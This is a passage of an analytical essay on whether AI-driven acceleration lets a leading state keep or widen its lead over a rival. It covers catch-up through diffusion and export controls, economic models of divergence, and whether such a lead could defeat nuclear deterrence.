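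Many researchers expect AI to take over more of AI research soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. A September paper on the pace of AI, by Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others, cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the magazine Exame. If those forecasts are right, r will matter much more than it does now, because Eth and Davidson's model describes research done without people.

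### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit test of the present loop, in which people still do much of the research. They ask whether progress would speed up if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their answer depends on the return to research, how much AI gains from better algorithms, and how much research effort gains from better AI. The return to research corresponds closely to r, and they put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

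The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many tests. By one estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. With a return of 1, the next tripling can come as quickly as the last only if those seven points also triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

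The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, which would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs. They also think the effect is probably growing, because recent models have helped research much more than early ones did.

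The result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that efficiency rises tenfold a year across the whole development process. If that replaces the tripling in their calculation, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But if the real gain in productivity is twofold, the gain per point is about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

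In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They do not find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also find the loop too weak at present, but their figures imply that it must become less than twice as strong, or about three and a half times as strong if the gain in productivity is only twofold. Naam reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat, and sees no sign that AI progress as a whole is speeding up. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

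Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith, summarises several later contributions. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before, and conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went very quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous mathematical problems, and that the same persistence helps in AI research. His comparison is weakest where research needs experiments, because an AI researcher often has to train a large model to find out whether an idea works, while a mathematician can check a proof without training one.

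The strongest evidence for acceleration in Smith's summary comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data. METR was confident that AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR is independent of Anthropic, so this is better evidence than Anthropic's own account. But the analysis uses Anthropic's private measure of capability, and outsiders cannot check the data.

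### The growth law that fits the evidence

Public measurements currently fit exponential growth. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues treat each point as the same proportional gain in capability, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth. Like the capability ratio, that result depends on the scale.

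On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency and quadrupling the computing power used for training would add about 16 points a year. That is close to the rise Epoch measures, and the extra computing power accounts for more than half of it. The two figures match partly because the estimate uses Epoch's data for the relationship between computing power and capability. Still, companies could produce this trend without any self-sustaining loop if they kept buying more chips and hiring more researchers. If the purchases stopped, progress would probably slow.

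Premise 1 is therefore true if it means only that better AI helps produce better AI. The evidence does not yet support the stronger version that premise 3 depends on, in which a lead makes progress accelerate by itself. METR's findings about Anthropic are the best reason to think this could change soon.

A faster rise in the index would not be enough to show the change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why using R_AI, a measure of the feedback's strength relative to the growing difficulty of research. When R_AI is above 1, each improvement has a larger effect on the next cycle of development, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. More productive research can speed up progress without changing R_AI. R_AI can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. The arrival of reasoning models shows how a single discovery can make the index rise at a faster but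 still steady rate.

Better evidence would be growth that sped up over several generations of models while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before. Researchers could also directly measure how much each extra point on the index adds to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to test this in randomised trials, and to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would speed up progress only a little, a million automated researchers would be much less alarming. However, CSET warns that experts' assumptions about AI research differ so much that new data may not bring them to agree.

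## Whether the side left behind catches up

The arithmetic of a delay left out diffusion. Even when progress compounds, a follower recovers from a delay if it picks up the leader's advances quickly enough. Premises 2 and 3 therefore both depend on how fast those advances spread.

### Hoarding and its costs

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, the source of the comparison with steamships, also argued that an AI project could keep its advances to itself. He expected leaks to become only slightly more common as AI progress sped up, because people would still work in human institutions and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. Britain failed to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. He also doubted a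 project would have to sell its advances to survive. The AI laboratory DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose expectation of gradual progress was Kokotajlo's starting point, replied that hoarding discoveries costs too much. A company that licenses its discoveries can use the income to make more and to license those of other companies. Christiano also thought that AI progress depends less on rare insights than on computing power, energy and data, which a project has to buy from the rest of the economy. If AI made that economy grow very fast, a project relying on investors' money would soon be poor compared with competitors that sold their products. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that a company could avoid some of this cost by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with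 its search engine.

States can afford to hoard AI advances more easily than companies can, because a government can tax a whole economy to pay for a secret project that has no customers. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could.

Kokotajlo's later correction favours the follower. He returned to his image of two cars accelerating up a ramp and supposed that 90% of the ideas the leading project uses are public. Those ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks a great deal. Keeping a three-year lead while progress accelerated would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the 20th century. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secrets.

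*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares the two cases in simulations with illustrative numbers. When laboratories improve themselves strongly but share little, small differences between them accumulate over successive development cycles, and their capabilities gradually diverge. In another scenario, three developers exchange improvements freely. None could sustain acceleration alone, but together they do, because each one's advances make the others more productive. A state that struck a rival under those conditions would also slow its own progress.

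### Catching up with the leader's own AI

Parker Whitfill doubts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that recursive self-improvement would favour the United States over China. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models.

One reply is that a leading company would keep its best models for its own research and sell only weaker or more specialised ones. It could also limit how much each customer uses them, since a large staff of automated researchers needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors cannot train on it. A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would bypass all these precautions.

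However, access to the leader's model would not by itself put the follower ahead, because the leader has the same model and probably more chips. If the leader can run 100,000 automated researchers and the follower only 10,000, the follower starts the next round with equally good researchers but a tenth as many. Cunningham and colleagues warn that under self-sustaining acceleration, even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power.

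### How copying shrinks a gap

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models diffusion by assuming that the follower closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. It measures both the time lead and the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and remain ahead.

The leader's time lead can differ from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Suppose the leader gains one point of capability a month, while the follower gains 0.6 points from its own research plus a tenth of the gap from copying. The gap settles at four points, where copying supplies the missing 0.4 points a month, so the follower is four months behind. If a strike then stops the leader, the follower needs about five months to draw level, because it gains less from copying as the gap narrows.

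Now suppose the strike stops the follower for three months instead. The gap widens from four points to seven. When the follower resumes work, it has more to copy, so the extra three points shrink by about a tenth each month, and half of them are gone after seven months. The effect of the delay gradually wears off, whereas without copying it was permanent.

Compounding works against the follower. In Roodman's growth equation, it widens a small proportional gap each year at B times the current growth rate. If capability grows at 50% a year and B is 1, compounding widens the gap at 50% a year, and a follower that closes 30% of the gap a year by copying still falls behind. If B is 0.5, compounding widens the gap at only 25% a year, and the same follower gains ground. But if growth then speeds up to 100% a year, the rate returns to 50%, and the follower loses ground unless copying has sped up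 too. It therefore matters whether leaks accelerate along with AI, and Kokotajlo thought they would not.

### The RAND model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) combines these forces in a model of two competing economies. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, uses the title phrase for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening an early AI lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. He distinguishes this capacity for dominance from any intention to use it, and he allows that such a regime can end.

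The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their AI (the technology gap, Δx), how widely their economies use it (the deployment gap, Δz), and the chips, data centres and energy available to run it (the hardware gap, Δh). All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.125 means the leader is 13% ahead, and 1 means the leader is 2.7 times as far along.

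Each year the technology gap changes by φ + λx·Δx + β·Δz. The first term, φ, is a temporary head start. If a strike stops the follower's research for three months while the leader's keeps growing at 50% a year, φ is 0.5 for those three months and the gap reaches 0.125, the same 13% lead as in the earlier example of two equal programmes.

The second term determines what happens to the gap afterwards. When λx is negative, the gap shrinks in proportion to its size, because the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. A value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. When λx is positive, a larger gap grows faster. Premise 2 is in effect the claim that λx is positive. The table shows how a 13% lead changes under different values of λx, excluding the effects of deployment.

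| λx | Leader's technology relative to the follower's after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | Over 100 million |

The last figure is no more credible than the infinite capability that the hyperbolic law gave for month 24.

The third term, β·Δz, represents learning by use. A country that uses AI more widely gathers more data and experience, which improve its technology. Better technology in turn makes wider use worthwhile, an effect whose strength is ρ. The deployment gap also has its own growth rate, λz, which is always negative in the model because followers adopt the technology too and markets fill up.

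These two effects can form a flywheel, in which technology and deployment strengthen each other. The flywheel can produce lasting divergence even when λx is negative, if βρ is greater than λxλz. Here βρ measures how strongly technology and deployment push each other forward, and λxλz measures how strongly both gaps tend to close. Suppose both catch-up rates, λx and λz, are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and an early lead fades, but if both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though technology on its own would spread to the follower.

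Hardware can interrupt the flywheel, since a country cannot run more AI than its data centres allow. But it can also create a reinvestment loop. The leader's higher income pays for more data centres, which allow wider use of AI. The leader learns more from that use, which improves its technology and raises its income again. The strength of the link from income to hardware is μ, and Sytsma compares the top of its range, 0.1, to a wartime mobilisation of 10% of national income. If technology and hardware gaps both close at a rate of −0.2, and investment follows productivity quickly, a μ of 0.1 makes the leader's advantage grow whenever β exceeds 0.2. With μ at 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, far above the model's maximum of 1.

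### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, deployment and hardware, after which it faded. He also compared economies where capital moves quickly to productive uses with ones where investment lags. The table gives the shares of runs after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

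| Head start | Capital | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to grow, but income gap under 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of runs converge however long the head start is. A longer head start moves many of the remaining runs above the 100-fold mark, but it does not make more of them diverge. This follows from the equations. In the table of λx values, a lead of any size fades at −0.3 and grows at 0.3. When λx is 0.5, doubling the three-month halt would make the technology lead reach 100-fold in about year six instead of about year seven.

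For premise 3, the length of the delay therefore matters less than the regime in which it occurs. If λx is negative and the other loops are weak, a target could lose two years and still recover. If the regime is divergent and the two states start equal, even a small delay determines which one pulls ahead.

Even when the two sides diverge, the gap can stay small. In the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though a few runs reach it in three years.

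Of the runs that reached 100-fold, 96% had an intelligence explosion, which in the model means a positive λx. Another 80 runs, or 4%, reached it through the reinvestment loop. Only two reached it through the flywheel alone, partly because wider use of AI soon runs into a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment takes over.

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap once the leader's income was five times its own. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware for the rest of the 20 years. The strongest version succeeded in 92.8% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5% of cases with one. A milder version, which limited the leader's sales and influence in other countries' markets, hardly worked against an intelligence explosion. Strong denial that began while the gap was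 still small succeeded in about a quarter of the cases with an intelligence explosion.

The difference between 92.8% and 11.5% depends partly on how weak the strongest simulated denial is. It lowers λx by only 0.06, when λx can be as high as 0.5. A campaign that kept destroying the leader's data centres would probably lower it far more. So although a target that takes these results literally would think it dangerous to wait and see, the simulations do not show that a follower facing an intelligence explosion has no effective response.

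### Why the shares are not probabilities

These results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they shouldn't be read as an 80% chance that AI leads last. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in five-eighths of the runs, and every run with a positive λx diverges. If the upper limit had been 0.10, λx would have been positive in only a quarter of the runs. He chose wide ranges to explore what could happen, and says the results are not forecasts.

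The lower limit has some basis in history, since studies of research spending usually assume that technical knowledge loses about 15% of its value a year. The upper limit comes from the Forethought work on automated research. Sytsma assumes that automation quadruples the speed of the leader's software progress, that half of this progress is relevant to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives diffusion. These assumptions give 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5. If only a twentieth of the speed-up survived, the result would be about 0.1. The upper limit therefore depends on how fast advances are assumed to spread, which is the matter in dispute.

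Another weakness is that the calculation estimates how fast a leader with automated research would pull away from a follower without it, whereas λx measures how much faster the leader pulls away for each unit of its existing lead. The two agree only when the technology gap is 1, or 2.7-fold, so the estimate is a poor guide to the 13% gap that a short strike might open. In that case, it may matter more whether the strike comes just before the target automates its own research.

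The model also assumes that AI can perfectly substitute for human labour. If people remain necessary for much of the work, extra AI at first adds less to output, which weakens the loops that run through deployment. Sytsma finds that this assumption could make the income gap either larger or smaller, depending on how much AI each side already uses. The model also keeps the strength of catch-up constant as the gap grows. He notes that if the follower tried harder as it fell further behind, the gap could become very large but stable instead of growing without limit.

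The model also leaves out alliances and political responses. A follower in the model cannot borrow computing power from a friendly state or persuade the leader's suppliers to sell to it, and the leader's voters cannot demand a slowdown. The model's final output is income, and it does not cover how an income gap would translate into military power.

### Lags that researchers have measured

No one can observe λx directly, but researchers regularly measure how far one group of AI models is behind another. They most often compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and eight index points since January. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three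 months and seven points.

These figures suggest that open models have roughly kept pace during a period of fast progress, but do not show them catching up. The change from three months to four is small enough that it could come from the timing of a few releases, so it does not prove that open models are falling behind.

The lag depends on what a test measures. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The cyber figure probably matters more than the average when judging a strike meant to slow a rival, since cyberattack is one way a leader might use its advantage. Public tests may also understate the lag, because followers can train their models on similar questions.

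A lead of only a few months can also come with a sizeable capability gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched the score of GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach 60.

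There is some evidence that developers improve most where they are weakest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that when a developer of large language models was ten points further behind the best rival in a category of task, its next release typically improved there by an extra 4.8 points. This resembles a negative λx, but part of the effect may be chance, because a model that scores unusually badly once will tend to do better next time. The catch-up also depended more on the developer's own weaknesses than on unusually strong rivals, so developers may have been fixing known faults rather than copying the leader.

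### Why an open-model lag is not a national lag

The lag of open models behind closed ones is different from China's lag behind the United States, though commentators sometimes conflate the two because many of the best open models are Chinese. American companies also release open models, such as Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. The model table that Epoch AI published with its May estimate lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. None of these comparisons includes models that a company or government has built but not released, which would be the ones that matter in a secret race.

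Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's top models were "several months or more" behind those of the US (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

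Open models set a minimum level of AI for any state with enough chips to run them, even one that has lost all its own laboratories. As long as companies keep releasing these models, a delay cannot leave such a state much further behind the leader than the open models are. This guarantee would be weaker for China, because a strike on Chinese laboratories would also prevent the release of some of the best open models.

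### How China has kept up

Chan describes several ways Chinese laboratories have stayed close despite having fewer chips. One is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a more advanced one. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns. The campaigns used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from. Chinese companies have probably also used smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad.

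However, Chan does not think copying explains most of the progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and Chinese researchers have published advances that American researchers recognise as original. DeepSeek, for example, reduced the computing power and memory that a model needs to process long texts, and another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, adopted the method. A state with strong researchers would therefore still make discoveries of its own while recovering from a strike, even if the attacker blocked every leak.

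American restrictions on chip exports are the closest real example of one state slowing another's AI. Since October 2022 they have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. They resemble a lasting cut in growth more than a pause, so by the earlier arithmetic they should lengthen the time lead each year. Chan believes that the controls have slowed China in the near term, yet Chinese labs are still close behind. No one knows how close they would be without the controls.

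The controls also led the Chinese government to begin a national effort to make the whole chip supply chain independent of the United States. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China, a market in which the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's best, and factories still struggle to produce advanced ones in large numbers. Even so, Chan thinks the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the longer run. The growth equations do not include this kind of government response.

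Spending on hardware gives more reason to expect divergence. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to figures Chan gave in April. A side that lags only slightly in model quality can therefore still be able to run far fewer models. DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to match American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost, but the essay version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that more efficient models do not give a country more data centres or get its businesses to use AI.

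China might still lead in deployment while trailing in technology. Chan says its policymakers care less about reaching AGI first than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services, and that they see robots as a particular Chinese strength. In the RAND model, Δx would then favour the United States, while Δz might favour China. A strike on China's most advanced training centres would leave much of its deployment advantage intact.

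All these lags come from peacetime, when rivals can read each other's papers, buy access to each other's models and order chips through third countries. After a strike, an attacker that wanted to keep its lead would try to close those channels. It could cut off foreign customers, press its allies to stop selling chips, and ask its companies to release fewer open models. The target might still obtain the attacker's latest model, but it would need working data centres to run it. If the strike had destroyed those, how quickly the target recovered could depend on whether another country would lend it computing power.

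## Whether better AI gives power over a nuclear-armed state

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. A slowing strike might leave one of them with much weaker AI, but that state could still destroy the other's cities. Under premise 4, a large capability gap gives the state ahead power over its rival. This is true of two nuclear powers only if AI can defeat the rival's nuclear weapons, or if the leader gains some power that the rival cannot use those weapons to resist.

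Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a first strike is suicidal as long as both sides have this ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue rivals in many ways but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly would remove that fear, and the prospect of one triggers sabotage under MAIM. They think a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure would give only subnuclear dominance.

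### Routes from better AI to domination

The most direct route is a disarming strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would make such a strike possible. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones that cross the border unseen to sabotage nuclear forces. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) also thinks a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. The leading state would have to find every weapon, track the ones that move and destroy them all almost at once. It would also need enough confidence in the plan to risk losing its own cities if the strike failed.

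Missile defence would stop the weapons after launch. Aschenbrenner points to Israel's reported interception of 99% of 300 Iranian missiles, and suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. However, a defence that stopped 99% of 300 nuclear missiles would still let three through. A disarming strike would leave fewer missiles to intercept, but the strike and the defence would both have to work almost perfectly. If the follower had 400 warheads, and the strike destroyed 95% of them and the defence stopped 90% of the rest, two would still arrive.

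A third possibility is a cyberattack on a government's nuclear command systems. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking could shut down a less advanced military, perhaps even before the leader had widely deployed its new AI. This would need no new factories, so it may be the quickest way to exploit a short lead. But the leader would have to break into systems that the follower has isolated from outside networks, and keep them disabled long enough to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

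AI might also invent weapons that no one has yet imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns", and Aschenbrenner mentions a way of deactivating nuclear weapons remotely. Because nobody can list the steps for building such a weapon, the possibility is hard to refute, but there is also little evidence for it.

The last route is economic and needs no attack. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson argues that faster-than-exponential growth would favour any country or trading bloc with more than half of world output. A country or bloc with less than half would face a larger bloc that could trade internally and grow faster. He thinks a rise in share like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution could take the United States from about 25% of world output to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more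 than half.

The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, and Davidson is unsure it could. For example, American AI companies would compete to advise German factories on making robots, which would put the robots in Germany. One reader of the Forethought essay replied that leaks and spying would largely cease once AI systems, rather than people, held the secrets. On that view, even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the rest of the world if other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

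### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that no AI lead is likely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, for example, has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

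On this view, economic growth alone does not enable the leader to conquer a nuclear-armed follower. The leader would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon expects neither.

A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and no one can rehearse it under real conditions. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. The leader could improve the odds by aiming several weapons at each launcher, but that would not help if its intelligence about the launcher's position were wrong, and it could not discover the error without attacking.

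The follower can also make itself unpredictable. Fearon's example is a general who privately flips coins to choose among several plans of attack. Better AI could not predict the choice, because it would have no access to the results of the coin flips. The follower can isolate its command systems more thoroughly from computer networks, and protect its radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

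The follower can respond to missile defence by changing how it delivers its weapons. It could use manoeuvring missiles, torpedoes hidden on the seabed, or small bombs smuggled into the leader's cities in advance. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could move its missile submarines to Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. He also cites Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with smuggled drones as a sign that smuggling can work. But that attack also supports Aschenbrenner, who expects drones to get past an enemy's borders and attack its nuclear forces.

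Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden leap in military power large enough to justify preventive attacks or an intensive arms race. If he is right, a state has much less reason to launch a strike to slow a rival's AI development, and the rival has less reason to see such a strike as the beginning of its subjugation.

### Geist on the limits of computing

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist reached a similar conclusion about disarming strikes. Lin (2025) explains the book's two main arguments in a review of the same title.

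The first is that more data cannot make up for unreliable data. A report about missile launchers may come from a faulty sensor or an enemy agent. Analysts need a theory of what is reliable to decide which reports to ignore, and any further data they use to build that theory may be unreliable too.

The second argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Each new sensor rules out some possible positions for the enemy's forces, but the computer must also reconcile that sensor's readings with those from all the others. This work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power. Launchers move every day, so if the calculation takes longer than that, the positions it gives will be out of date.

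Lin notes that the result applies to the worst case, so real battlefields may be easier, and that computers can often find an approximate answer quickly. But an approximate answer is much more useful in conventional war than in a disarming strike. A general can win a battle without finding every enemy tank, while a single missed submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The follower can also make the problem harder by adding decoys.

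Military leaders have overestimated new sensors before. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Lin, writing at the end of that period, still describes nuclear forces as able to survive a first strike. In another review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) reports Geist's view that forces keep escaping detection through movement, ambiguity and complicated surroundings.

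Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the state that is hiding its weapons. That state knows its own forces and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks, while its enemy has to guess what it will do. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI-generated deception as a possible superweapon, but a follower could use the same deception to conceal its launchers. The follower would still need enough working computers to run that AI, and a strike on its data centres might have destroyed them.

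### Capabilities that would defeat any reply

Fearon admits that some imaginable AI capabilities would defeat every defence. He compares the debate to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI can break into a command system, the follower can disconnect that system from the network. If AI can brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders or the officers who run the system, Fearon is not sure what anyone could do. He adds that the country might then have several worse problems than nuclear weapons.

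He thinks policy cannot be based on the assumption that AI will have unlimited powers of this kind. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to destroy AI research everywhere at once, including at home, because no country could trust even its own government with such AI.

Fearon's conclusion is therefore a judgement about which powers AI is likely to give, and it doesn't prove that deterrence will survive. Geist's argument is closer to a proof, but it concerns finding weapons from sensor data and would not apply to an AI that could persuade a submarine's crew to switch sides. A target with weak AI also can't be certain which powers the leader has acquired, and as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, what it fears may matter more than what the leader can actually do.

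### Coercion short of conquest

A state that leads in AI might be able to coerce a rival whose nuclear weapons survive, but being stronger may not be enough. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the dispute. Conflict with nuclear weapons is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war or by making limited use of its weapons. The side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about keeping power than the United States cares about removing him, and American superiority has given the United States no noticeable ability to make him give up his weapons.

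Nuclear deterrence protects a state's vital interests better than its lesser ones. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory from a nuclear power in some cases. If China obtained better AI targeting first, for example, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

A leader could also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a risk of nuclear war. It might first require inspectors in the target's data centres, then a limit on chip purchases, and a year later the closure of the largest laboratory. No single concession would threaten the target's survival, but together they could stop it from ever catching up, without an invasion. If AI capability has a ceiling, the leader needs a method like this to make a temporary gap permanent.

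Whether the target gives in depends on how much it values its AI programme. A government that accepts the first three premises would regard the programme as essential to its survival and might run nuclear risks to defend it. Believing the argument could therefore make the target harder to coerce. But if the target made no nuclear threat after the earlier attack on its data centres, the leader may doubt that it would make one over the next demand.

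Nuclear threats are also a poor defence against covert sabotage. If the leader secretly corrupts one of the target's training runs every few months, the target may not know who did it, or even that anyone did, and it can hardly make a nuclear threat each time a model performs badly. Fearon's argument therefore applies much more strongly to conquest than to this kind of interference.

### Whether the target can restore its deterrent in time

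Fearon and Lin both expect a threatened state to protect its nuclear forces, but doing so takes time. Fearon acknowledges that the speed of the response depends on politics and organisation. In discussing conventional missile forces, he says it would help if the defender had time to adjust.

Suppose the leader invents a sensor that can find submarines. The target learns of it six months later and needs another year to put a countermeasure into service, so its submarines are protected from month 18. If the leader needs two years to build and install enough sensors, it never gains an advantage. If it needs only six months, the target's submarines are vulnerable for a year.

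Suppose a slowing strike delays the countermeasure by three months, to month 21. The target is still safe if the sensors take two years, but if they take six months, it is vulnerable for 15 months instead of 12. The strike creates a new vulnerability only if the sensors are ready between months 18 and 21. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a short delay usually matters less than how quickly the leader can deploy its inventions.

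Many countermeasures need little AI. A state whose data centres have lost power can still move its submarines, keep bombers in the air, build decoys and print code tables. But to protect itself against AI hackers, it may need advanced AI of its own to find the flaws in its software before they do. Fearon thinks one-sided superiority in cyber operations could greatly strengthen a state's conventional forces, at least in the short run, although he doesn't know whether such superiority is realistic. A strike on AI data centres would harm the target's security most by weakening its cyber defences.

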